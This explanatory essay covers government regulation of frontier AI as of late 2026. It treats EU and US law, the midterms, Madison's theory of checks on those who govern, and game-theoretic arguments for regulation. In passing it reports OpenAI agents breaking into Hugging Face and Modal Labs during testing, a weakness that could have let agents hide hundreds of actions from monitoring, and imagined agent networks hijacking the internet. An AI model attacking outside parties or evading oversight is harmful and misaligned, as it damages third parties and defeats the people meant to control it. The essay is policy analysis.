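# Government Regulation of Advanced AI: The Arguments For and Against, and Who Checks the Regulator

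## What is being argued about, and where the law stands

Government regulation of advanced AI means binding rules on the companies that develop the most capable AI systems, backed by a government's power to punish or forbid. It does not include voluntary promises by those companies, however detailed. Advanced AI, which the industry and most lawmakers call frontier AI, means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. These models can write, program, analyse documents and, increasingly, carry out long tasks on a computer without a person involved at each step.

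Today's frontier model will be ordinary in two years, so a statute needs a fixed way to define the term. Legislators usually choose the amount of computation used in training. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US House of Representatives, covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a hundred trillion trillion), according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Computation is only a rough measure of capability, because better methods can produce a more capable model with the same amount of it. But it is useful because a company can calculate it before anyone knows what the finished model can do.

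Few companies can pay for training on that scale. The main American ones are Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, and several Chinese companies are close behind. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, estimates that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

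People who want regulation are mostly concerned about three kinds of harm. The simplest is misuse, in which someone deliberately uses a model to do damage. The standard examples are a cyberattack and a biological weapon, both of which Amodei (2026) gives in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Another is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot stop it or do not notice in time. A small real case came in July 2026 when, during a test, an OpenAI agent (a model that takes actions on a computer) hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. Stan (2026) noted in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that European regulators gained their powers only days later.

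The third harm is concentrated power. Whoever controls the most capable systems may gain an advantage over everyone else that elections and markets cannot easily undo. In *America's AI Governance Crisis Is a Democracy Crisis*, the consumer advocate MacCleery (2026) lists both the concentration of power in a few giant companies and the government's use of surveillance and data as weapons. A state can plausibly present itself as the public's defender against hackers and runaway software, but it is a more awkward defender against concentrated power because it is one of the parties that might end up holding that power.

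### The range of government measures

Governments have many instruments short of taking over the industry. In rough order from weakest to strongest:

- Disclosure: a company must publish its safety plans or report its accidents, and otherwise decides for itself.
- Liability: people whom a model harms can sue, and courts make the company pay afterwards.
- Audits: outside examiners test the models or check the company's claims, sometimes as embedded evaluators with continuing, employee-like access.
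- Pre-deployment approval: a company may not release a model, or use it internally, until an authority permits it.
- Waiting periods: a company must let a fixed time pass before a new model may help to build its successor.
- Capability ceilings: a company may not train or run models above a set level of ability, at least until its safeguards catch up.
- Bans: the law forbids a kind of system outright.
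- State ownership: the government owns the developer, or builds the systems itself.

Waiting periods address a worry specific to AI, called recursive self-improvement. This is when AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, with less and less human involvement. If each generation helps build the next one faster, people have less time to study any of them, and a compulsory delay would restore some of that time. Amodei proposes 60 to 90 days.

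The order of the list is only rough, because a measure's scope can matter more than its type. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that on 2 December 2026 the European Union began to apply a ban on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. A ban is one of the strongest types of measure, but this one barely affects the training of new frontier models. An approval rule that covered every internal use of a model would intrude far more on a laboratory's daily work. Liability is also hard to place, because it doesn't require companies to get an official's permission, but one large judgment could cost a company more than a regulator's fine.

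### Two questions that people run together

The public argument over "AI regulation" involves at least two questions, though much of it treats regulation as a single thing to be for or against. One is whether government should regulate AI companies. The other is what limits should bind government's own use of AI, for instance in policing, border control, intelligence or war.

A person can answer yes to both and want strict rules for laboratories and the police. MacCleery comes close to this. She objects to the recommendation in the White House's March 2026 framework for AI legislation that Congress create no new regulator, and to the framework's lack of a privacy standard or limits on surveillance. Other combinations are just as coherent. Someone who distrusts the state may want to restrict the government's use of AI but leave companies alone. A government that wants more control may prefer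 strict rules for companies and few for itself.

European rules on AI companies are currently further along than those on several sensitive government uses of AI. The European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026. The EU's AI Act has also banned some practices that a state might well want to use, including social scoring and the untargeted scraping of facial images, since February 2025, with limited exceptions. But its detailed requirements for AI in law enforcement, migration and the administration of justice will apply only from 2 December 2027, because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains.

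Whether government should regulate advanced AI and who should check the regulator are logically separate questions, but they keep arising together in political debate. An authority that can inspect a model, or withhold permission to sell it, has power over the company that makes it, and could use that power for purposes that no legislator intended. James Madison's argument of 1788, that a government must control the governed and must also be obliged to control itself, is therefore relevant to AI regulation.

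### The law in December 2026

The European Union has the most developed binding regime. Since August 2025, the AI Act has placed duties on companies that offer general-purpose models, with heavier duties for models that could create large-scale ("systemic") risks. Developers of these higher-risk models must test them adversarially, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market and fine a provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). A company does not need the Commission's permission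 before it releases a model.

Enforcement is at an early stage. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 companies had replied by October, and Arab48 notes that such a request alone does not establish a breach. In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. The unit that evaluates models began this work with 36 staff, which is few for the companies it has to examine.

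In the United States, the binding rules written for frontier developers are state laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents to the state and not punish whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), and imposes comparable duties. Neither law requires developers to get state approval before releasing a model. Illinois has also enacted a frontier law. These laws are a small part of state legislation on AI. A trade association counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law.

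Congress has passed no comprehensive AI statute. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) still described the states on 2 December as acting in the absence of one. The Trump administration has put much of its effort into preemption, which means federal law overriding state law on the same subject. In December 2025 the president signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The March framework followed, and in July the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, sought comment on a statement that some state laws already conflict with federal rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of the three is a statute. Congress has the power to preempt state AI laws but has so far declined to use it. In July 2025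 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on those laws from a budget bill.

Federal law sets no general safety duties for the companies that train the models, but other laws still affect them. People can sue a developer under ordinary tort law, and federal export controls restrict the sale of advanced chips to China. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department extended those controls on 16 November with an interim rule aimed at Chinese developers who rent computing power in data centres abroad.

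A voluntary agreement takes the place of such duties. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord relies on companies to police themselves, as the headline of the Associated Press report, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), indicates. A company that abandons it breaks no law. Amodei, whose company signed, welcomed the accord and added that one company abandoning its commitments would be enough to put the public at risk, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

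### The November election

The midterm elections of 3 November 2026 help determine who writes the next American AI law. Democrats took both chambers of Congress from the Republicans (Mesa, 2026, *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats*). By 1 December, Lau and colleagues put the margins at 259 to 173 or better in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. When the new Congress sits in January 2027, Democrats will not have the 60 votes that most bills need in the Senate, and they will be well short of the two thirds of each chamber needed to override a presidential veto. A federal AI law therefore needs some Republican votes and, in practice, President Trump's signature. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) treats the scope and timing of any law as uncertain, although pending bills range from incident reporting to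 a prohibition on superintelligence.

The states face fewer obstacles. Democrats also won six more governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more state governments.

AI was a bigger issue in the 2026 elections than in any before. Crowell & Moring, a law firm, cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres, the large buildings full of computers on which AI runs, a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. Lau and colleagues read the result as an apparent mandate to address AI policy, but it may be a mandate on data centres more than on AI in general. Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, split the same 56% into 23% "crucial" and 33% "major", and as they report it, the question was about data centres. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also found that data centres were a major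 factor for more than half of voters, though not the most crucial issue.

People object to data centres for reasons that have little to do with rogue agents. In an August survey of 1,000 American adults, which its researchers describe in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), 65% opposed having a data centre in their community. Asked why in their own words, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment, 15% mentioned their quality of life, and 13% expressed broad distrust of AI and its industry. Voters also approved 40 of 41 ballot measures that limited data centres. These results show that the industry is unpopular and give politicians a motive to act against it, but they are weak evidence that the public has a view on waiting periods or model audits.

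### The camps

The disagreements do not follow party lines. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, proposed a law that would have required frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. The Republican White House told the state senate that the bill was "unfixable", and it died there (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

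Amodei is among those who want to slow development without stopping it. He calls a stop infeasible and undesirable, and on 30 November he published principles for legislation that include testing, embedded evaluators and a power to block dangerous models. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, would permanently ban superintelligence (roughly, AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities) and pause advanced AI development until federal rules exist, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, doubt that any authority can yet judge dangerous models case by case. President Trump favors light rules, arguing that heavy ones would slow American progress and help China catch up.

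People also disagree about which level of government should act. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group of technology companies, wants one national standard. Fiefia would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government and keep fraud, deepfakes and children's safety with the states. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, wants Congress to match the strongest state protections.

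Others are concerned first with who would have control. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself, and wants society to stop entrusting Amodei with so much power. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, instead considers the regulator the weak point of Amodei's plan. According to Freedom Bunker, he complains that Amodei writes at length about making AI systems behave as people intend, but does not ask how to ensure the same of the officials who could shut those systems down.

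## Madison's argument about controlling those who govern

In 1788, James Madison answered a version of Le Pogam's complaint about Amodei. He was writing newspaper essays with Alexander Hamilton and John Jay, later known as the Federalist Papers, that urged New York to ratify the proposed US Constitution and so create a stronger national government. Opponents feared that this government would become tyrannical. Madison argued that its structure would make officials restrain one another, rather than promising that good people would run it.

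All three authors signed as "Publius", so some copies of *The Federalist 51* still list the author as "Hamilton or Madison". Historians generally credit Madison.

### From angels to auxiliary precautions

The central argument of Madison's *Federalist No. 51* takes up only a few sentences. Spelled out, it has five steps:

1. People are not angels. Some will harm others if nothing stops them, so a society needs a government.
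2. Officials are people too. If angels governed, nobody would need to control them, but angels do not govern.
3. Whoever designs a government therefore has two tasks, in this order: "you must first enable the government to control the governed", and then "oblige it to control itself".
4. Elections are the primary means of doing the second task.
5. Experience shows that elections are not enough, so a constitution also needs "auxiliary precautions", meaning further controls that work alongside elections.

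The third step of Madison's argument puts the power to govern before the limits on government, so quoting him only for those limits leaves out half of what he argued. He thought a society in which a strong faction can freely oppress a weak one is as anarchic as a society with no government.

Elections can fail to control officials who hide what they do or gather powers that no voter meant to give them. They can also reward abuse when most voters want it. Madison considered protecting minorities with a guardian "independent of the majority", such as a hereditary ruler, but rejected the idea because a power that depends on nobody may take the majority's side or turn on everyone. He preferred a large republic with so many interests and sects that an unjust majority would seldom form.

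The idea of rule by a guardian has returned in arguments about AI. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, quotes an Axios report that a common view inside Anthropic is that humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent systems. Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will to AI, and said that legitimate democratic processes must govern AI. Someone who holds the view could reply to Madison that a well-built machine would be the angel he thought unavailable. But people would still have to find out whether it was one before they gave up the power to correct it.

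### Why written limits fail

Madison gives his evidence that elections are not enough in *The Federalist 48* (1788), which came out a week earlier. He asks whether a constitution can simply mark out what each branch may do and trust "these parchment barriers against the encroaching spirit of power". Most of the American states had relied on such barriers, and he cites two as cases where they failed.

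Virginia's constitution required the legislative, executive and judicial departments to stay separate. But it left judges and executive officials dependent on the legislature for their pay, and in some cases for keeping their jobs. Thomas Jefferson, a former governor of the state, reported that the legislature had often decided cases that belonged to the courts and was getting into the habit of directing the executive. He did not think people were protected by having many legislators or by electing them, writing that "173 despots would surely be as oppressive as one."

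Pennsylvania had a council of censors, whose duties included checking whether the branches of government had kept to the constitution. The council met in 1783 and 1784 and found that the legislature had flagrantly violated it. Legislators had passed many laws without printing the bills for the public to consider. They had also violated the right to trial by jury, changed judges' salaries that the constitution had fixed, and decided cases that belonged to the courts. Both sides in the council accepted most of these facts.

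Two states are a small sample, and Madison was an advocate who chose his own examples. Still, both states had suitable written limits on power, and those limits failed. An AI statute that merely forbade an agency to use its inspections for political ends would be the same kind of written limit.

### Ambition against ambition

If written limits on power are not enough, someone has to want to enforce them. Madison's solution was to give officials a selfish reason to do so: "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." A senator who lets the president take over the Senate's powers becomes less important, so vanity gives even an unprincipled senator a reason to resist.

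The separation of powers only works if each branch has a will of its own, so Madison wanted the members of each branch to depend on the others as little as possible for their appointment and pay. He made an exception for the appointment of judges, because judges need special qualifications and because permanent tenure soon ends any sense of dependence on whoever appointed them.

In Federalist No. 48, Madison argued that separate branches should still be "connected and blended" just enough for each to have some control over the others. One such control is the executive's veto over legislation. Madison doubted that an absolute veto would be safe, or sufficient by itself. The executive might lack the firmness to use it on ordinary occasions and might abuse it on extraordinary ones. The same doubt applies to an official who can block an AI model, a power that Amodei's November principles include.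 Such an official may be too timid to block anything in a quiet year, and may block the wrong company's model for a bad reason in a crisis.

The last device is federalism, which divides power between the national government and the states, and then among the branches of each. Madison called this a "double security" because the two levels of government watch each other while each also controls itself. Federal preemption of state AI laws would remove part of the check between the two levels.

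Madison thought that people used rival interests to make up for missing virtue "through the whole system of human affairs, private as well as public". Applying this method to companies therefore extends his argument only slightly.

### What a working check needs

Neither essay contains a checklist for judging a proposed check, but it is possible to draw one from them. A working check needs four things:

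- Information: the watcher must be able to find out what is happening. Madison complained that a legislature can "mask" its encroachments under complicated and indirect measures, and Pennsylvania's rule about printing bills was an attempt to prevent this.
- Authority to act: the watcher must be able to stop the abuse, or make it costly. Madison calls this "constitutional means".
- A motive: the watcher must have something to gain by acting, or something to lose by staying silent. Madison pairs "personal motives" with constitutional means in the same sentence.
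- Independence: the person under scrutiny must not control the watcher's job, pay or instructions. Without independence in pay, Madison wrote, a judge's independence in everything else would be "merely nominal".

Madison discusses the information condition least, but it may be the hardest to meet for AI. In Prospect's *Politicians have got no hope when it comes to AI* (2026), the columnist asked chatbots which lawmakers had the expertise to question AI developers. ChatGPT named one of the 650 members of the House of Commons, and Claude named four members of the US House of Representatives. Chatbots' answers are poor evidence, and legislators can hire experts, but few would claim that legislatures have plenty of this expertise.

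Independence can be missing even when the other three conditions hold. The US government has a centre for testing AI models, and its staff may come to understand them well. But Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, points out that the centre is part of the Commerce Department, whose head the president can fire at will. This leaves the centre better placed to check a company than to check the administration.

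### An illustration with three watchers

The independence of watchers is easy to underrate because adding another watcher seems to add safety. The numbers below illustrate the point and don't describe a real institution.

Suppose that an inspector, a court and a legislative committee each miss a certain kind of abuse 30% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss it in 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 of cases, or 2.7%. Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the person committing the abuse controls all three, and that when this happens none of them reports it. The chance that the abuse escapes is then:

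0.20 + (0.80 × 0.027) = 0.2216, or about 22%

Adding a fourth watcher of the same kind, whom the same person would also control, only lowers the chance to 0.20 + (0.80 × 0.0081), or about 21%. In general the chance is c + (1 − c)mⁿ, where c is the chance of common control, m is how often each watcher misses and n is the number of watchers. Adding more watchers never lowers the chance below c.

| Arrangement | Chance that every watcher misses the abuse |
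|---|---|
| Three independent watchers | 2.7% |
| Three watchers, 20% chance of common control | 22% |
| The same, with a fourth watcher under the same control | 21% |
| Three better watchers, each missing only 10%, 20% chance of common control | 20% |
| Three original watchers, chance of common control cut to 10% | 12% |
| Three original watchers, 20% chance of common control, plus a fourth whom nobody controls | 7% |

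On these numbers, having one watcher outside the controller's reach helps far more than training all the others better. Watchers can also come under common control without bribery or orders. If three examiners all rely on documents selected by the same company, they can all miss the same problems, and the arithmetic is much the same.

The calculation leaves out deterrence, which adds to the value of checks. It also leaves out false alarms, which become more frequent as more watchers gain the power to stop things.

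### Companies and regulators under the same premise

Madison's premise that people are not angels applies to everyone, including those who run AI companies. They work under competitive pressure with very large fortunes at stake. Amodei accepts this about his own industry. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that he warned against trusting big technology companies to regulate themselves. He is also wary of governments, and writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that they have "grave powers" and should usually not use them too hastily.

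It is a mistake to argue that an agency should decide because companies are self-interested, or that companies should decide because officials are. Each argument applies the premise of self-interest to only one side.

Governments and AI companies both need checks, but differences between them affect how much checking each needs and what sort. Voters can remove a president, but they have no such control over an AI company, and Lovely objects that nobody voted for the attempt to build machines that replace people. Only a government, however, can imprison people. Strict licensing can also strengthen whoever holds the licences. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023) argued that licensing and surveillance of models would concentrate power.

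So the premise bears much more on how to regulate than on whether to. Whether to regulate depends on how dangerous the systems are and on whether companies will restrain themselves, and we cannot answer either question from a general view of human nature. The premise could count against regulating at all only if nobody can design a regulator that meets the four conditions, in which case a sceptic may reasonably prefer to have none. The Advocates' *Freedom First* comes close to this argument when it asks regulators to prove that a restriction is necessary, narrow and unlikely to produce the concentrated power it was supposed to prevent. That demand is fair, but it should apply equally to people who would leave the decisions with a handful of companies, because those companies would then hold the power.

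### What recent writers take from Madison

Writers on AI draw opposite conclusions from Madison's reasoning, mostly because they disagree about who already holds the dangerous power. *The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026), by a professor of political economy, argues that the companies do. Anthropic has published a "constitution" that sets out how its model Claude should behave, and the professor objects that the company writes, interprets and enforces it, and can rewrite it at any time. The professor compares this arrangement to the rule of Frederick the Great of Prussia, whose enlightened values did not bind his successors.

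The professor proposes an outside board of five to seven people with guaranteed access to safety tests and internal deliberations, and perhaps the authority to delay a release by 90 days. The enforcer does not have to be a government, as long as the company cannot dismiss it or rewrite its contract. Such a board would have information, authority and independence, at least on paper, but it is less clear what its members would personally lose by keeping quiet.

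The Western Journal's *The Constitution Never Anticipated Artificial Intelligence* shares the same worry about concentration and proposes limits on government. Its author fears a fusion of federal agencies, AI companies and their investors, in which Washington both regulates the technology and governs through it. The article calls on Congress to require constitutional impact assessments for major government systems, and human review whenever they materially affect citizens.

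David Kotter, in Townhall, rejects replacing concentrated corporate power with concentrated government power. He hopes that competitive markets will limit monopoly and the rule of law will limit surveillance. Markets meet only some of the four conditions. A competitor is independent and eager to expose a rival's failings, but it sees little of the rival's unreleased models and has no authority to stop them.

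In 2023, The American Conservative's *Constitutional Intelligence* applied the angels passage to AI itself and then to the experts who would oversee it. It opposed a global expert body and argued that international agreements on AI should go to the Senate as treaties and that the states should be free to set their own AI policies.

Other writers expect the state to have a large role and ask how to divide its power. In *Locked Down*, Leicht thinks governments will take control of frontier AI on national security grounds, whatever anyone prefers. He wants them to spread that power between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the executive and the legislature, and between government and third parties. *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) proposes applying federalism to the technology itself. Local operators,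 answerable to their communities, would run the parts of a system that no single company controlled.

*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) goes furthest, treating certain advanced AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises, and proposing that all four check one another. This is a claim about the systems' function and does not attribute personhood to them. The independence condition is a problem for this proposal, because a system that a company trains and can retrain is a doubtful check on that company.

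The founders had to win over people who feared the new government, and they did it partly by limiting its powers. In *Does AI governance needs a "Federalist papers" debate?* (2025), a contributor to the online forum LessWrong asks whether anyone is taking the same approach to designing an AI regulator.

### Party loyalty

Madison expected legislators to defend the legislature, but many members of Congress now support or oppose the president depending on whether he belongs to their party. The law professors Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes based their 2006 *Harvard Law Review* article, "Separation of Parties, Not Powers", on this behaviour. It argues, according to The Law School Magazine's *A Theory of Government Reenvisioned*, that competition between parties drives American government more than competition between branches. If they are right, a president whose party also controls Congress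 faces a much weaker check than the constitutional text suggests.

Before Levinson and Pildes, Lowi (1997) had examined in *President v. Congress* what a two-party "duopoly" did to the separation of powers. The constitutional scholar Akhil Amar also writes that, where parties are concerned, today's Constitution differs dramatically from the one Publius described. While Levinson and Pildes describe a lack of motive to resist the executive, Wald (2007), a retired federal judge writing with a co-author, argues that Congress has let its working methods decay so far that it cannot stand up to an overbearing executive even when it wants to.

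Defenders of the system reply that parties can do some of the checking. The Heritage Foundation's *The Rise and Fall of Political Parties in America* credits parties with strengthening the legislature against the accumulation of power elsewhere. The Constitutionalist's *Separation of Powers?* (2021) grants that parties check one another, but regards it as a sign of breakdown when legislators invoke constitutional principles only while the other party holds the White House. The incoming Democratic Congress will have a partisan motive to check President Trump that its predecessor lacked.

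This preserves part of Madison's argument, but the remaining check depends on election results, which makes it unreliable for a law that has to last for decades. One-party government also makes it more likely that the three watchers are under common control. A statute could give the minority party some powers of its own, such as a right to demand documents from the AI regulator, so that at least one watcher has a rival's motive whichever party wins.

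### Emergencies

Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, also law professors, think the Madisonian system has already given way. In *The Executive Unbound After the Madisonian Republic* (2011), they argue that a strong presidency is inevitable in the modern world and that nobody should try to undo it. Crises require speed, voters demand it even in calmer times, and Congress and the courts are slow. On their account, politics restrains a president in practice much more than law does. Vermeule expects the change to stop short of "some sort of Caesarism" (quoted in Harvard Law School, *New book by Vermeule and Posner*). In an interview with Stern (2011), he explained why the change did not especially worry him.

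Even critics accept much of the book's description. Gene Healy's review called its factual case "quite strong" but objected to the step from "this is how things are" to "this is good". A reviewer for the Mises Institute, a libertarian organisation, attacked the book's main reassurance, that presidents have little reason to invent emergencies because they lose office if they ignore public opinion. The reviewer argued that the prospect of losing office may stop a cynic, but not a leader who sincerely believes in a terrible policy.

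Others think the book underrates law, as the title of Mortenson's *Law Matters, Even to the Executive* suggests. Huq's (2012) review, *Binding the Executive (by Law or by Politics)*, opens in the White House on 25 September 2008, during the financial collapse. Four days later the House of Representatives voted down the administration's rescue bill. Even in a panic, the executive needed a statute to spend on that scale, and it got the money only after Congress passed a revised bill.

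Madison knew about the problem, and noted that many of the Pennsylvania executive's breaches came from "the necessities of the war" or followed recommendations from Congress or the commander in chief. The criticism is still serious for AI, because a regulator whose job includes stopping cyberattacks and runaway agents will often act in haste and partly in secret. Public opinion, the check that Posner and Vermeule rely on, fails the information condition when the public cannot see what the executive has done.

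Madison's checks also assume that governing takes many people. The Senate can supervise the executive by confirming its most senior officers, because any one official below them can do only limited damage. But the Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* argues that an AI system could eventually do the work of an entire bureaucracy. It argues for extending this kind of scrutiny from the government's top appointments to its largest uses of AI.

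## The case for government action: why companies may not slow down on their own

Self-interested people often have good reasons to be careful. An airline, for example, loses passengers if its planes crash. Madison's premise therefore does not settle whether AI companies will restrain themselves, and anyone who wants the government to step in has to explain why ordinary self-interest would fail in this industry. The usual explanation concerns who suffers the harm, who can pay for it, who can see it coming, and what happens to a company that slows down alone.

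### Harms that the company does not pay for

A company that releases a risky model collects the revenue, but others may bear much of the damage. Economists call such a cost an externality, and factory smoke is the textbook example. OpenAI agents, for instance, have attacked outside companies that had not agreed to be targets. They hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 and also broke into at least one other company, Modal Labs, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

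Liability gives a developer a reason to care about other people's losses, but no company can pay more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion could earn $20 billion by releasing a model that has a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $50 billion, so a developer that had to bear all of it would hold the model back. But this developer can lose at most $500 billion, so its expected loss is only $5 billion, and on average it comes out $15 billion ahead by releasing the model. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. A higher penalty after the event doesn't solve it, because the developer couldn't pay it.

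Those figures are invented, but people in the industry do talk about very large losses. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) imagined a group of agents as badly behaved as the ones in July but more capable. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is one executive's guess, but damage on that scale would strain even the largest developers.

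### What outsiders cannot see

Customers, investors and insurers could punish a careless developer if they knew which one was careless, but they mostly know only what the developer chooses to tell them. In 2026, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI systems, reviewed OpenAI's internal system and found several new weaknesses, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI has also informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, a list that an outsider would have struggled to compile.

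Sometimes even the developer cannot tell how dangerous its models are. Anthropic (2026) admitted in February that some of its models had clearly approached the danger thresholds in its safety policy, and that its tests could not show whether they had crossed them. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. More powerful models were available before longer laboratory studies could be finished.

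Inconclusive tests are a problem for both sides. They weaken the argument that informed customers will discipline developers, but a government examiner would have to use the same tests. A law can require companies to share what they know and fund better tests, but it cannot make the current tests more accurate.

### The race as a game

Competition is the last part of the explanation. Suppose two companies, A and B, must each choose whether to develop their next model carefully or fast. The numbers below, invented for illustration, represent how well each company does.

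| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| A is fast | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Company A does better by going fast whatever B does. If B is careful, A gets 4 by going fast and 3 by being careful. If B goes fast, A gets 2 by going fast and 1 by being careful. B reasons the same way, so both go fast and get 2 each, although each would have gotten 3 if both had been careful.

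Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios applies the term to the AI race. Neither company in the example is malicious or mistaken about the risks. Exchanging promises doesn't help, because each company still gains by breaking its promise, whatever the other does.

A government can change the numbers. Let F be the size of a fine, p the chance that the regulator fines a fast company, and e the chance that it fines a careful one by mistake. On average a fast company then loses pF and a careful company loses eF. If B is careful, A does better by being careful too when

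3 − eF > 4 − pF, which simplifies to (p − e)F > 1.

If B is fast, the comparison is 1 − eF > 2 − pF, which simplifies to the same condition, (p − e)F > 1. The 1 on the right is what a company gains by going fast, so the fine has to outweigh that gain after allowing for the regulator's mistakes.

| Chance of a fine for a fast company (p) | Chance of a fine for a careful company (e) | The fine must exceed |
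|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 1.25 |
| 60% | 10% | 2 |
| 30% | 10% | 5 |
| 60% | 50% | 10 |
| 50% | 50% | No fine is large enough |

If the regulator is as likely to fine a company for going slow as for going fast (p = e), the fines give companies no reason to slow down. With both chances at 50% and a fine of 4, each company loses 2 on average whatever it does. Both still go fast, and each ends up with 0 instead of the 2 it would have had without fines.

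Political favouritism has the same effect. If a company expects a fine because it has angered the government, or expects none because it has friends in office, then p equals e and the threat of a fine gives it no reason to be careful. Even people who care only about AI safety therefore have a reason to want Madison's controls on the regulator.

Under this condition, a fine smaller than the gain from going fast won't deter a developer even if the regulator never makes a mistake, because p − e can't be more than 1. If reaching the European market first is worth more to a developer than the AI Act's maximum fine, the fine alone won't deter it, and the Commission's power to restrict access to that market matters more.

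Unlike A and B, real companies meet again with every new generation of models, so each can threaten to answer one fast round by going fast from then on. A then chooses between getting 3 in every round and getting 4 once, followed by 2 in every later round. If A values each round at d times the one before it, A does better by being careful when 3/(1 − d) is greater than 4 + 2d/(1 − d), which means when d is more than one half. But this works only if each company can see what the other did and there are later rounds worth competing in. Recursive self-improvement threatens the second condition, because the winner of one round might pull so far ahead that the others never catch up.

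The payoffs could also be wrong. If a company believes that going fast endangers the company itself, the table's payoff of 4 for going fast against a careful rival is too high. If that payoff were 2.5, a company with a careful rival would prefer to be careful too. Going fast would still be the best response to a fast rival, so the companies could get stuck in a race that neither wants. But they would need reliable assurance about each other more than they would need fines, so the case for a government role would become a case for inspection and disclosure.

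### A pledge withdrawn

The best-known evidence that competition weakens companies' safety promises is Anthropic's change to its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks. Since 2023 the company had said it would not train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, which implied that it would pause if they were not ready. It dropped that language on 24 February 2026.

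Its reasoning closely follows the game. According to the new policy, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulators' involvement.

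A company that wanted to escape an expensive promise would give the same explanation, so Anthropic's explanation proves little. The promise was also weaker than it looked. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the earlier policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same thresholds without equivalent safeguards. They had already thought the company was unlikely to pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments.

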